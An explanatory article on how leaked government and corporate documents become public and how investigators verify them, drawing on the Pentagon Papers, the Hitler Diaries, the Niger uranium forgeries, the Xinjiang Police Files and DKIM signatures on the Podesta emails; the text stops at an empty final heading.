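# Verifying Leaked Government Documents and the Delayed Disclosure of Safety Information

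## How do secret documents reach the public?

Governments and companies keep many records secret, including some about public safety or why a country went to war. Some of these records eventually become public. A *withheld document* is a record kept from the public by classification, a court order, censorship or the holder's own choice. Classification is a government's formal marking of a record as secret. *Declassification* is the formal removal of that marking, after which an archive may release the record. A *leak* is the release of non-public material to outsiders without the holder's formal authorisation.

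The Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, became public in parts over forty years and by several routes. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, commissioned the study in 1967, and a task force under the analyst Leslie Gelb delivered it in January 1969. It ran to 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages, with "Top Secret — Sensitive" on the cover. Kobrick (2019) reports in *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* that there were only fifteen copies. The study traced how successive administrations had gone further into the war than they admitted. It indicated, for instance, that President Lyndon Johnson decided in April 1965 to use American ground troops for offensive action and hid the change from the public.

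### The routes

A document's *provenance*, the documented history of who made it, held it and passed it on, varies with the route it takes to the public. So does somebody's choice of which pages the public would see.

The Pentagon Papers first came out through an insider, Daniel Ellsberg, who had written part of the study. In 1969, at the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the Pentagon, he read all of it and began to photocopy it. He urged Henry Kissinger, the National Security Advisor, to read it, and gave excerpts to antiwar members of Congress, none of whom agreed to release it. In *Daniel Ellsberg’s Relations with Neil Sheehan, as Told in “Secrets”*, Ellsberg recalls that he also gave parts to researchers at the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank. In March 1971 a copy reached Neil Sheehan of the *New York Times*. Kobrick writes that Ellsberg delivered it; The Intercept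 (2023) adds that Sheehan had lied to Ellsberg. Even in a well-known leak, it can be unclear how the documents changed hands, but once an insider comes forward, outsiders can at least check that he had access. Ellsberg held back the volumes on peace negotiations, and the *Times* printed a small part of what remained.

Documents stolen by outsiders are harder to trace. The thief is usually anonymous, so nobody can question him about what he removed or added. In 1971 activists had to break into an FBI field office to get its files, whereas hackers now copy whole mail servers. Nieman Reports' *The Ethics of Leaks* describes one such case, the 44,053 emails and 17,761 attachments of the Democratic National Committee that WikiLeaks, a site for leaked material, published online in searchable form. Even a release of that size involves selection, because somebody chose which organisation to target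 and when to publish, in this case just before the party's convention.

Officials also leak on purpose, to advance a policy or to protect themselves. Max Frankel, the *Times*'s Washington bureau chief, told the court in 1971 that the government stamped nearly everything in foreign policy secret, then disclosed much of it in its daily dealings with reporters. James Comey, the former FBI director, later testified that he had a friend share the contents of his own memos with the press. Readers usually don't know the source of such a leak, though the reporter does, and they should assume that the official withheld whatever would have hurt his case.

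Documents declassified after a fixed term have the most reliable provenance, because the archive releases its own copy and can account for where it has been. Government reviewers decide what to release and what to black out (*redact*). But a term can expire without anyone acting on it. Prados (2011), in *National Archives (NARA) Releases Pentagon Papers!*, reports that the Obama administration inherited more than 400 million pages of records that had been kept secret beyond any reasonable term.

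A freedom-of-information request begins with a member of the public, who asks an agency for a record. The agency must either produce it or find a legal ground to refuse, so it decides which pages to release. Documents obtained this way have good provenance, but requesters must know enough to ask for them. The files stolen from the FBI in 1971, for example, mentioned something called COINTELPRO. According to a book excerpt in The Intercept, the reporter Carl Stern then used information requests to show that it was a secret operation against left-wing groups. A newspaper report preserved by Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, says the government's lawyers argued that no private party could lawfully compel production of the Pentagon Papers. If they were right, nobody could have obtained the papers by request in 1971.

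Court exhibits come with a date, a named filer and an opponent with a strong reason to expose a forgery. But the parties choose them to win a case, and a judge may seal them for years. In the Pentagon Papers litigation, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold filed a sealed brief on the passages he thought most dangerous. Historians can now compare the brief with those passages.

Finally, a legislator can table a document, which in Commonwealth usage means laying it before the chamber or a committee so that it enters the official record. The record shows who tabled the document and when, but not necessarily how the legislator got it. On 29 June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel convened the Subcommittee on Buildings and Grounds, which he chaired, read part of the Pentagon Papers aloud and had the rest entered into the hearing record. Beacon Press, a Boston publisher, published the Gravel edition that October.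 The National Archives (2011) notes that Beacon's editors rearranged the volumes and that the edition is missing words, paragraphs and even full pages, possibly because the senator's copy was poor.

### Authenticity, accuracy and completeness

A document is *authentic* if the stated author made it at the stated time and nobody has altered it since. It is *accurate* if its contents are true. It is *complete* if nothing is missing that would change how a reader understands it. People who argue about leaks often treat these as one property, which causes much confusion.

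An authentic record can be a poor guide to events, as two statements from the Vietnam years show. American Heritage quotes an assurance that there was "every reason to believe" that operations in Vietnam would succeed in 1964. On the same day, McNamara told Johnson in a private memo that the situation was "very disturbing" and, unless the trend turned within months, would probably end in a neutral or Communist-controlled state. An authentic transcript of the assurance would leave out the memo, which readers most needed to see alongside it.

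The Pentagon Papers were incomplete in two ways. The study itself relied mainly on files in the office of the Secretary of Defense. Air Force Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers* (2007) reports that Gelb's team held no interviews and consulted no other federal agency. The copies of the study that circulated after 1971 also left out parts of it. Compared with the Gravel edition, the 2011 release added about 2,384 pages, or 34 per cent of the report.

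An official edition can be less complete than a leaked one. The House Armed Services Committee also published the Papers in 1971, after a declassification review. Prados found that this version kept very few documents dated later than 1963, and so lost almost all the evidence on the Johnson years. He also found that reviewers had cut heavily on the Gulf of Tonkin incident and the coup against South Vietnam's President Ngo Dinh Diem. The leaked, uncensored text in the Gravel edition included many documents from after 1963.

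### Why the lawsuit settled authenticity

The *Times* began publishing the documents on 13 June 1971. The next evening, the Attorney General, John Mitchell, sent the newspaper a telegram. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *War Documents Publication halt requested*, he wrote that the published material "bears a top-secret classification", warned that publishing more would cause irreparable injury to the country's defence, and asked the newspaper to return the documents to the Defense Department. This request is evidence that the government believed the documents were genuine, since it would have denounced a forgery.

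In the lawsuit that followed, the more the government argued that publication would cause harm, the more firmly it vouched for the documents. To stop publication in advance, which no civilian federal authority had ever done to a newspaper, its lawyers had to show that the contents would damage national security. *Permanent Injunctive Relief Against the Publication of the Defense Department Vietnam Study* (1971), a memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, suggested arguing that publication of "top secret" documents was damage enough. Both that argument and Griswold's sealed brief depended on the documents being real. The brief identified sensitive material by volume and in one case by page, citing page 129 of Volume IV-C-6(b) for an intelligence estimate of Soviet reactions to the war.

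No judge had to rule on whether the Pentagon Papers were genuine, because neither side disputed it. *United States v. New York Times Company* (Gurfein, 1971), the first order in the case, still referred to "alleged" secret documents. The government's admission carries weight because the government had the most to gain from a denial. Officials also believed in private that the Papers were genuine. In a telephone call on publication day, transcribed in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, deputy national security adviser Alexander Haig described the leaked material to President Nixon as "all of the White House papers". On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the government had not justified a ban on publication.

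All this happened while the public was still unsure how the documents had leaked, which shows that a document's authenticity can be certain before its source is known. The Pentagon was telling reporters that it could account for all its own copies, and Papers Past's *Pentagon Documents Newspaper attacks ban as unconstitutional* described the source as "still unknown".

The inference has limits. The government confirmed that the study existed and that the newspapers were drawing on it, but it did not and could not confirm every line they printed. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who thought the government's case was empty, accepted that it might not know exactly which documents the *Washington Post*, the second newspaper to publish, was holding. A suit of this kind also does not show whether a document is accurate or complete. The inference applies only when the plaintiff argues that the document is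 secret, since someone who sues for libel over a document is claiming that it is false.

### Four dates, and the difference between delay and suppression

Measuring how late a disclosure came requires four dates. The *event* is the decision, accident or failure. *Internal discovery* is the day someone in the responsible organisation learns of it. *Notification* is the day the organisation tells the affected party or the competent authority, and *publication* is the day anyone can read about it. The *disclosure delay* is the time from event to publication.

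The delay between an event and its public disclosure has three stages, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In the first, the event goes undiscovered because nobody is monitoring, records are poor or subordinates hide their mistakes. Monitoring and inspection help at this stage, but a reporting deadline does not, because the organisation doesn't yet know there is anything to report. In the second, the organisation knows about the event but has not notified the authority, perhaps because it fears liability or does not yet understand what happened. A legal reporting deadline and protection for employees who speak up can shorten this stage. In the third, the authority also knows, and may or may not have good reasons to wait before telling the public. A fixed term for secrecy, an outside judge or a persistent press shortens this stage.

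The dates of an event, its discovery, notification and publication do not always fall in that order. The people who made Johnson's decision of April 1965 knew of it at once, so event and discovery coincide. Publication came six years and two months later. The notification date is harder to determine. After reading the first articles, Senator George McGovern accused McNamara of having lied to Congress about the war, and even Nixon had not been aware of the study until the *Times* wrote about it.

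The newspaper held the documents for a small part of those six years. Sheehan had them by 23 March 1971, 82 days before the first article. He told the Academy of Achievement that he and an editor had spent two weeks hidden in a Washington hotel going through them. In Salon's *How the New York Times published the Pentagon Papers* (2017), the project's editor recalls that the newspaper's outside law firm advised against publication and then declined to represent the paper. Chief Justice Warren Burger complained in his dissent that the *Times* had taken three months over a study that the courts had to assess in days.

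A holder *delays* a document if it means to release it later, and *suppresses* it if it never means to release it. Outsiders can't easily observe intentions, so in practice they have to look at whether the holder named a date or condition for release in advance, and what it did when the date came or the condition was met.

Griswold's sealed brief gave temporary reasons for keeping the Papers secret. Foreign governments were still carrying messages between the two sides, talks about prisoners of war were under way, and the pace of troop withdrawals depended on allies whom the Papers might offend. Prados, a critic of the secrecy, says these reasons expired when the war ended in 1975. The government released the negotiation volumes, which Ellsberg had not leaked, roughly on that schedule, with cuts later in the 1970s and in full in the early 2000s. The rest of the study was still officially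 secret by then, even though Ellsberg had leaked it and anyone could buy it in a bookshop. The bureaucracy had "lost" information requests in the 1980s and 1990s. When Prados asked for a declassification review, his request stalled because the Papers were already in the queue for a different review, which came to nothing.

Prados's account suggests that the Papers stayed closed through neglect, with no sign of a decision to keep them closed for good. To someone waiting to read them, though, 36 years of neglect look the same as suppression. The National Archives released the report on Monday, 13 June 2011, forty years to the day after the first article. WYSO's *After 40 years Pentagon Papers declassified in full* (2011) reported that the marking on the blue cover remained in force until that day. In the final days officials had argued that eleven words on one page could still do grave damage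 to the United States, but the Archives released the report without redactions.

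## How do investigators tell whether a leaked document is genuine?

The American government confirmed that the Pentagon Papers were genuine by suing over them, but the recipients of most leaks have to verify the documents themselves. They can trace where a document has been, examine its paper, signatures and layout, compare its contents with facts that a forger could not have known, and watch how the alleged author reacts. Failing a single test can prove that a document is forged, but passing one only makes forgery less likely. How much less likely depends on how hard the test would have been for a forger to beat.

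### Provenance

An investigator who can name everyone who has held a document knows who could have tampered with it. The surest check is to get a second copy from the original system. The Intercept describes a case from 2018, when a disillusioned WikiLeaks volunteer sent it a saved copy of a private Twitter group with 11,000 messages, along with her password. The reporter logged in, found the same conversation and downloaded it again to compare the two copies. Only somebody inside Twitter could have planted fake messages in the second copy, because it came directly from the company's servers.

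Sources who hack a system can rarely give an account of how they got the documents that outsiders can check. An anonymous hacker supplied the Xinjiang Police Files, tens of thousands of files from police computers in two counties of Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the state has interned Uyghurs and other minorities on a vast scale. Zenz (2022), the researcher who received them, reports in *The Xinjiang Police Files* that the hacker attached no conditions, stayed anonymous out of fear and explained how some of the decryption worked. Outsiders can check almost none of that. But a real hacker and a forger would both have reasons to hide, so the lack of a checkable account is only weak evidence of forgery.

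A forger can make a false account of a document's origin more convincing by building it around a real event, as happened with the Hitler Diaries. In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had bought some sixty volumes in Hitler's handwriting. According to the supplier, an aircraft carrying Hitler's papers had crashed near Dresden in April 1945, and the volumes had reached a general in East Germany. The crash was real, and *Stern*'s reporter found the graves of the dead. But nobody at the magazine could question the general, who was the crucial link between the crash and the diaries.

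An archive's own copy normally has the best provenance, but even an archive can contain forgeries. In the early 2000s, three books cited papers in the UK National Archives at Kew as evidence for startling claims about the Second World War, including that British agents had murdered Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In 2005 a document examiner tested some of these papers for a newspaper, and the archives' own investigation later identified 29 forgeries in 12 files. Some had laser-printed letterheads. The archives could account for the genuine wartime folders but not for every loose sheet inside them, and somebody had apparently carried the forgeries into the reading room and slipped them in. Prosecutors brought no charges.

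### Paper, signatures and layout

An anachronism is the most useful evidence an examiner can find. If the paper or ink did not exist on the document's stated date, somebody made it later, however plausible its contents. If the examiner finds no anachronism, the document may be genuine or the forger may have been careful.

The Hitler Diaries passed a handwriting test because some of the comparison samples were also forged. Three examiners compared pages from the diaries with supposed samples of Hitler's writing and correctly concluded that the same person had written both. Some of the samples came from the reporter's own collection of Hitler papers and had been forged by Konrad Kujau, the Stuttgart memorabilia dealer who forged the diaries. West German government laboratories then tested the diaries' materials and found a whitening agent that papermakers did not use until the 1950s. Kujau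 could not influence this test because the chemists needed no samples from him. On 6 May 1983, two weeks after *Stern*'s announcement, the Federal Archives declared the diaries a forgery.

Investigators can often check a leaked document without a laboratory, for example by comparing it with others from the same government. In February 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, a set of documents about an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. VOA reports that the agency compared their format, contents and signatures with other correspondence from Niger's government. CNN (2003), citing unnamed sources, reported that one letter was dated October 2000 but was on paper from a military government of the 1980s and had the signature of a man who had not been foreign minister for 14 years. CNN also reported that another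 letter had a "childlike" signature that was supposed to be the president's. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) adds that independent experts had also examined them.

An office might use up old stationery, and a clerk might mistype a date, but it is very hard to explain why a minister so long out of office would sign for the government. Anyone with a list of Niger's ministers could have caught the error. Such an error discredits the document but doesn't disprove the claim, since Iraq could have sought uranium from Niger even if somebody forged letters about it. ElBaradei called the allegations based on the letters unfounded, but said his agency would examine any new evidence.

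Many genuine documents have no formal features to test. Zenz contrasts two earlier leaks from Xinjiang. The main document of the China Cables (2019) was an official, stamped telegram signed by the region's second most powerful official. The Karakax List (2020), which gave reasons for the internment of 311 people, was a spreadsheet with no date, stamp or signature. Their absence is not evidence of forgery, because officials don't stamp their working spreadsheets. An examiner has to compare a document with others of the same kind that are already known to be genuine.

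### Facts that a forger could not have known

Agreement with the published record is only weak evidence that a document is genuine, because a forger can consult the same record. Konrad Kujau, who forged the Hitler diaries, took much of their content from a published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, so the diaries agreed well with known history. He also copied the book's mistakes. Mistakes shared with a book published after a document's supposed date are about as strong evidence of forgery as paper made after that date.

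Agreement with a fact that was not public is far stronger evidence. The Intercept gives an example from 2021, when a hacker sent it patient records from telehealth companies that worked with an American anti-vaccine group. The reporter compared the email addresses of 72,000 paying patients with those of about 38,000 users of Gab, a social network that someone else had hacked, and found several in both. One of these patients had posted on Gab about finally receiving the group's drugs, roughly a month after the consultation in the hacked record. The post was public, but a forger would have needed the hacked Gab data to connect it with that patient.

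Newspapers had to do this on a much larger scale with the Afghan war logs, some 90,000 secret American military reports that WikiLeaks gave to the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and *Der Spiegel* in 2010. None of the three claimed to know where the reports had come from. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *How WikiLeaks Outsourced the Burden of Verification* (2010) pieces together how they checked them. The *Times* spent about a month on the material and checked some reports against incidents that were already public or that its own journalists had witnessed. *Der Spiegel* offered to compare the logs with the German army's incident reports to parliament. The *Guardian* said, in an account quoted in CJR's *Gaining Readers’ Confidence In the WikiLeaks Dump* (2010), that its team first worked out more than 400 abbreviations and acronyms and then compared the logs with other records.

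The *Guardian* also concluded that some of the more lurid intelligence reports in the logs were unfounded. This did not count against the logs' authenticity, since soldiers write down rumours. When a document contradicts the facts, either a forger didn't know better or a real author was wrong, so the investigator has to judge which mistakes a real author could have made. A military analyst could easily believe a bad informant, but would be very unlikely to get the name of his own unit wrong.

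Nobody could check all 90,000 reports, and the newspapers could not check a random sample either, because they could verify only incidents that somebody else had also recorded. If 100 reports drawn at random all hold up, checkers can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 3 per cent of the whole set is false, since a sample of that size would miss every false report only about 5 per cent of the time if 3 per cent were false (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The newspapers' checks could not give that assurance, because a person adding invented reports to a genuine archive would choose incidents that nobody else had seen.

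A single researcher can do much of this checking, but some checks provide stronger evidence than others. The Xinjiang Police Files include 5,074 photographs that police in Konasheher county took of people in 2018. The researcher Adrian Zenz found 4,989 of those people in spreadsheets from the same cache. This tests only internal consistency, because a forger who made the photographs could have made the spreadsheets too. Zenz then looked for the people's identity numbers in other sources and matched 209. Of these, 195 were in internal government files he had obtained in 2019, nine were on government web pages, three were in a facial-recognition company's unsecured database, and two were in a public database of victims.

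One of the last two was a young mother. The police files and the victims' database agree on her town, house number, occupation and month of detention, but give different names for her village. Two independent records of a real person might be expected to differ in roughly this way, whereas a forger working from the database would probably have copied the village too. Zenz similarly argues that someone forging the whole set would have used many more identity numbers that were already public. This is a fair point, but it should not carry much weight, because thousands of matches could also have been taken as evidence that the files were genuine.

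Some of his other checks used public sources. A county government website confirmed the birth date, degree and police post of Konasheher's second-ranking officer. Satellite images showed a camp with four large four-storey buildings, consistent with internal papers that assigned guards to four areas with four floors. However, a patient forger could have used the website and the satellite images to create matching documents.

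The photographs would have been harder to fake. Those from a detention centre in Tekes, the other county, carry a single camera's serial number over more than a year, and their timestamps put the stages of a security drill in a sensible order. Anyone with the right software can edit such data, and the 5,074 portraits carry no camera data, only a date and time in each file name. So Zenz sorted the portraits by those times and viewed them in quick succession. Pictures from the same session showed the same wall marks, doors and guards, so a forger would have had to keep thousands of backgrounds consistent.

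News organisations also checked the files. The ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, writes that details in them match the accounts of former detainees. The cache also holds a confidential police order of July 2018 on watching a group of visiting European diplomats, and *Der Spiegel* obtained the European Union delegation's confidential report on such a visit that summer. A forger would have struggled to know about that report. However, the match is loose, because the order came from the police of Yili prefecture and the cities named in the report (Korla, Kashgar and Hotan) are all outside it.

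Zenz acknowledges the weakness of his method, which is that somebody who wanted to discredit research on Xinjiang could build a fake from published evidence and leak it on purpose. He answers that the set is so large and so visual that only the Chinese government could have produced it. He told DW that images are a lot harder to fake than documents, especially in such numbers. That argument will weaken as faking gets easier. His paper was peer reviewed, which is some protection against bad reasoning, but reviewers don't normally repeat an author's checks on the raw files. The files are probably genuine, and the main evidence for this is the photographs and the matches with material that was not public.

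### How the alleged author reacts

An admission is most convincing when it goes against the interests of whoever makes it, as with the Pentagon Papers. After ElBaradei's speech, the CIA might have defended the Niger letters, since the United States had passed them on. Instead, *Iraq* (2003), a secret CIA note written four days later and since declassified, states that the agency does not dispute his conclusion. It adds that the documents came from a foreign government and that the United States expressed concern about them when it passed them on. A denial from Iraq alone would have been weak evidence, because Iraq would have called the letters fake whether or not they were.

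Before publishing the Afghan war logs, the *New York Times* discussed them with the White House. It told its readers that officials "did not dispute that the information was authentic". The *Columbia Journalism Review* argued that the newspaper had in effect forced the administration to confirm the logs. "Forced" is a little strong, but the officials could have exposed a fake by checking the originals, and they had a strong reason to discredit the leak.

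A blanket denial is much less useful than a precise one, which gives reporters something to check. When the ICIJ and its partners asked about the Xinjiang files, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington complained of "all sorts of lies and disinformation on Xinjiang" and did not answer the specific questions. He did not identify any page as false or any person in the files as invented.

An institution's actions can be better evidence than its statements. Zenz recounts that in October 2019, some months after he first used leaked files from local governments in Xinjiang, the regional authorities ordered a clean-up of local data, especially evidence of people's "detention status". This suggests that such records existed, since officials seldom order the removal of records that don't. But the timing could be a coincidence, and an institution might also tighten its security after a fake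 leak.

### Putting the results together

The usual way to combine such findings is to work in odds. The investigator starts with the odds that the document is genuine before any test, and multiplies them by a ratio for each finding:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if genuine ÷ chance of the finding if forged)

Suppose a reporter receives an anonymous memo from inside a ministry. The numbers here are illustrative. From experience, she thinks one such memo in five is genuine, so the starting odds that this one is genuine are 1 to 4. The memo mentions an unpublished detail, such as the room and hour of a meeting, and a person who attended confirms it. She puts the chance of finding such a confirmed detail at 0.9 if the memo is genuine and 0.05 if it is forged. She then calls the ministry, and an official declines to comment.

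| Finding | Chance if genuine | Chance if forged | Ratio | Odds that the memo is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 4 |
| Unpublished detail confirmed | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Official declines to comment | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 6 to 1 |

The confirmed detail raises the probability that the memo is genuine from 20 per cent to about 82 per cent. The official's silence then raises it only to about 86 per cent, because officials often decline to comment on forgeries as well. Many ministries never discuss leaks, and a press officer may not know whether a memo is real. If the ministry always declined to comment, the probability of silence would be 1 whether the memo was genuine or forged, and the call would not change the reporter's estimate.

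The result depends heavily on the 0.05, the estimated chance that a forger would get the detail right. If the time and place of the meeting had been in an email to two hundred people, a forger might well have known them, and 0.5 would be a better estimate. The ratio would then fall from 18 to 1.8, and the odds after the confirmation would still be slightly worse than 1 to 2. The reporter should therefore spend much of her time finding out who else knew the detail. A failed check can be just as informative. If the person who attended says the meeting took place somewhere else, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.95, and the odds drop to about 1 to 38.

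Investigators can multiply ratios only when the findings are independent, meaning that one result does not make the other more likely, whether the document is assumed to be genuine or forged. If a rival newspaper also confirms the meeting and the reporter multiplies by 18 again, her odds rise to 81 to 1. But if the rival spoke to the same person, its confirmation was bound to follow from the first, and the odds should have stayed at 4.5 to 1. *Stern*'s three handwriting examiners are the classic case. An editor who gave each of them a ratio of 10 would have reached a combined ratio of 1,000, but all three were comparing Kujau's handwriting with other samples of Kujau's handwriting, so any number of examiners would have agreed.

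Readers could make a milder version of this mistake with the Afghan war logs. *Der Spiegel* told its readers that the three publications had researched their articles independently and had all concluded that the documents were authentic. According to CJR, the publications had also divided up some of the work and shared their findings and search methods. Because of this collaboration, their agreement is stronger evidence than one publication's conclusion but much weaker than three fully independent ones.

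### The Social Design Agency files

A leak published in 2026 is a useful example because several of its publishers described their checks. Journalists in Estonia and Armenia received several dozen files, apparently from the Social Design Agency (SDA) and officials who supervised it. The SDA is a Moscow public-relations firm that the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have sanctioned over disinformation campaigns for the Kremlin. The files include project plans, reports on completed operations and screenshots of internal chats.

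The origin of the files is poorly documented. Fact Investigation Platform, the Armenian fact-checkers who first reported on them, say only that they received a package, in all likelihood from a hack (*Կրեմլի հիբրիդային արշավները Հայաստանի ու եվրոպական երկրների դեմ․ գաղտնի փաստաթղթեր*, 2026).

Form does not help much either. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, a Bloomberg investigation, Baker and Bengani (2026) note that most of the files lack the firm's logo. European officials and researchers told the reporters that they believed the files were genuine because of their content and style. Some of the proposals resemble SDA papers that the US Justice Department and European media disclosed in 2024. This comparison rests on better samples than *Stern* had, since American law enforcement had put some of the 2024 papers into a court filing, as Espreso reported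 at the time. But anyone could have read and imitated those papers. The officials and researchers may also have been relying on the same papers, in which case their opinions together should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

Bloomberg's own check was more demanding. The screenshots show a system for managing 42 websites. Baker and Bengani looked these up in historical records of the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of site names and server addresses, and found that all 42 had existed. Almost all of them had used one server address in Russia, which also appears in the leaked documents. The reporters call this evidence difficult to falsify. A forger would have had trouble changing old directory records, but could have consulted them and made screenshots to match. The check therefore confirms that the network existed, but other files are needed to connect it to the SDA.

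Photographs of an operation in Paris may be the best evidence that the leaked cache is genuine. In September 2025, somebody left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around the city. A Serbian court later convicted three men who, according to the verdicts, had acted for Russian intelligence. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes an internal report on the operation that includes photographs of the heads taken before they were left at the sites. The photographs had never been public, so only the men, whoever gave them their orders, and perhaps the police could have had them. 5% would be a generous estimate of the chance that a forger outside that group had them.

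The alleged authors' reactions provide almost no evidence of whether the documents are genuine. Neither the SDA nor the Kremlin replied to questions, and Germany's domestic intelligence agency said it knew of the leak but declined to comment.

The files are very probably genuine records of a Russian influence operation, but Laine and colleagues concede that many have no clear author and could have come from the firm, the presidential administration or elsewhere. Some of the contents may also be false. One internal report claims that a fabricated story about a luxury flat for the Ukrainian president's mother could have reached 86 million views. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported that the file's metadata date it to 9 June 2025, a few days after the story first appeared. It could not verify the number of views, which a contractor reporting to its client has an obvious reason to inflate.

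## What can digital signatures and metadata prove?

A careful enough forger can beat most tests of a leaked document. A digital signature is much harder to fake, because only the holder of a secret key can compute it, while anyone can check it. Most mail servers now add one to outgoing email, usually without the author noticing. In 2016, these signatures let outsiders check stolen emails that one of the people involved had called fake.

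### How a mail server signs an email

A signer has two keys, a private one to keep and a public one to publish. The signer first computes a *hash* of the message, a short fixed-length fingerprint that changes if even a comma changes. In RSA, a common signature scheme, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. Leaving out some padding, the signer turns the hash h into a signature s, and anyone can turn it back:

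s = h^d mod n, and h = s^e mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. If the recovered h matches a fresh hash of the message, somebody with d signed that message and nobody has changed it since. A forger could work out d by splitting n into its prime factors, which is impractical only if n is large enough. In *Ok Google*, a 2020 post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green recounts that Google was still signing with 512-bit keys in 2012. The researcher Zachary Harris showed that rented computers could crack such a key in hours, and he forged emails from Google's two founders. Google then moved to much longer keys.

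DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) applies this scheme to email, to stop spammers from faking the sender's address. The owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a public key in the Domain Name System. Each message then goes through four steps:

1. The sending server hashes the body of the message.
2. It hashes chosen header fields, such as the sender, date and subject, together with the body's hash, and signs the result with the private key.
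3. It adds the signature to the message in a new header field, which also gives the domain and the name of the key.
4. The receiving server looks up the public key and checks the signature.

Anyone who has the raw message and the public key can repeat the last step years later, but DKIM's designers did not build it for this purpose. The standard, *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), explicitly excludes message archiving from its design goals.

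### The Podesta emails

In March 2016, hackers tricked John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, into giving up his Gmail password and copied his mail. WikiLeaks began publishing it that October. One email showed Donna Brazile, a senior Democrat and CNN commentator, passing the campaign a question about the death penalty shortly before a televised town hall that CNN co-hosted. When Fox News asked her about it, Brazile suggested that the emails were "doctored" (*Donna Brazile on claims Democrats incited campaign violence*).

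Robert Graham checked the message on his blog, Errata Security (2016), and concluded that she was wrong. The campaign's domain, hillaryclinton.com, had signed it. If the hackers or WikiLeaks had changed a word, the hashes would not have matched.

But the signature came from the campaign's server, not Brazile's, because the message was a reply from Jennifer Palmieri, a campaign adviser, that quoted Brazile's email. The signature therefore showed that the campaign's server had sent those words as a quotation from Brazile. Palmieri could in principle have altered the quotation before replying, though she had no apparent reason to. Brazile settled the matter in March 2017, when she wrote in *Time* that sending such emails was a mistake she would always regret.

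Other people ran the test on more of the collection. In *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* (Levine, 2016), a mailing-list discussion, email expert John Levine reports that he tested a couple of messages mentioned in the press and found their signatures valid. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation tested nearly 23,000 emails and reported the results in *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks*. About a quarter passed, another quarter failed, and the remaining half or so presumably had no signature to test. Anyone can download the emails and repeat the test, so the outlet's politics matter little here.

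A failed signature check is only weak evidence of tampering. A mailing list that adds its name to the subject line or a virus scanner that removes an attachment will also break the signature, as Specter, Park and Green (2019) explain in *KeyForge*. But the quarter of the messages that passed doesn't show that the rest are authentic, because anyone planting a fake would have put it among the thousands of unsigned messages.

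### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid DKIM signature shows that a server with the domain's private key signed the content, but not who typed the message. Callas (2016), one of DKIM's designers, warned in the same mailing-list discussion that a legitimate user of a mail system can forge a message from another user and still get it signed. A signature from a large company's server is therefore much stronger evidence against forgery by an outsider than against forgery by a colleague. It also does not show whether the message is true or, because it covers only that message, whether the leaker left out a reply that would have changed its meaning.

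Often there is no signature to check. A printout, a screenshot or text pasted into a new document lacks the hidden headers that contain the signature, so a reporter needs the raw message file. Some servers never sign messages. In 2017 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, received emails that Marc Kasowitz, then President Trump's personal lawyer, had sent to a critic. ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* explains that his law firm's server added no DKIM signature, but Google added a signature on delivery under a related system, Authenticated Received Chain (ARC). Google's signature linked the text to what Gmail had received, but was weaker evidence of what the firm had sent.

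Domain owners can also replace their public keys and remove the old ones, after which the check fails even for a genuine message. In *DKIM*, the software developer Ian Jackson (diziet, 2023) tested this on mail from the provider Fastmail. A message about two weeks old still verified, but Fastmail had already withdrawn the key for one nine days older. Anyone who saved a copy of the key beforehand can still use it. Google signed with a single key from 2012 to 2016, and in 2020 Graham used an archived copy to verify a 2015 email, supposedly from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Such a check depends on the archive being reliable, so it helps if several unconnected people saved the same key.

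Anyone who steals the private key can sign any message with any date, so the chance that a forged email passes the test is roughly the chance that the forger had the key. When someone raised this in the 2016 discussion, Levine answered that the hackers had phished Podesta and that there was no evidence of a break-in at Gmail itself. Callas replied that the keys had long been on outward-facing mail servers. Both points are fair, but forging mail from both domains would have required the campaign's key as well as Google's.

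The sender's computer writes the date on an email, and the signature shows only that the date has not changed since the email was signed. The key gives a rough check on the date, because a 2015 email should be signed with a key that was in use in 2015. Google's old key narrows the date to a period of about four years.

### Trusted timestamps

A third party can provide a firmer date. The person who needs it sends the file's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together without seeing the file. Anyone who later has the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the file existed by that time. A newspaper can timestamp a leaked archive on the day it arrives, to show later that its staff have not altered it since. Someone who holds a secret can also publish its hash before disclosing it.

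A dishonest timestamping service could backdate its stamps. Putting the hash in a public record that many people copy is safer, because a late insertion would be noticed. Specter and colleagues point out that several existing internet systems could serve as public clocks, including proof-of-work blockchains and the public logs of website security certificates.

A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date. A forger can stamp a fake today and release it in ten years, or stamp several versions of a memo and later reveal whichever one suits him. To show that a file is not older than claimed, its author can include something nobody could have predicted, such as a number from a *randomness beacon*, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed intervals. This shows that the file was finished after the number was published, though the text in it could be older.

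### Should old email stay provable?

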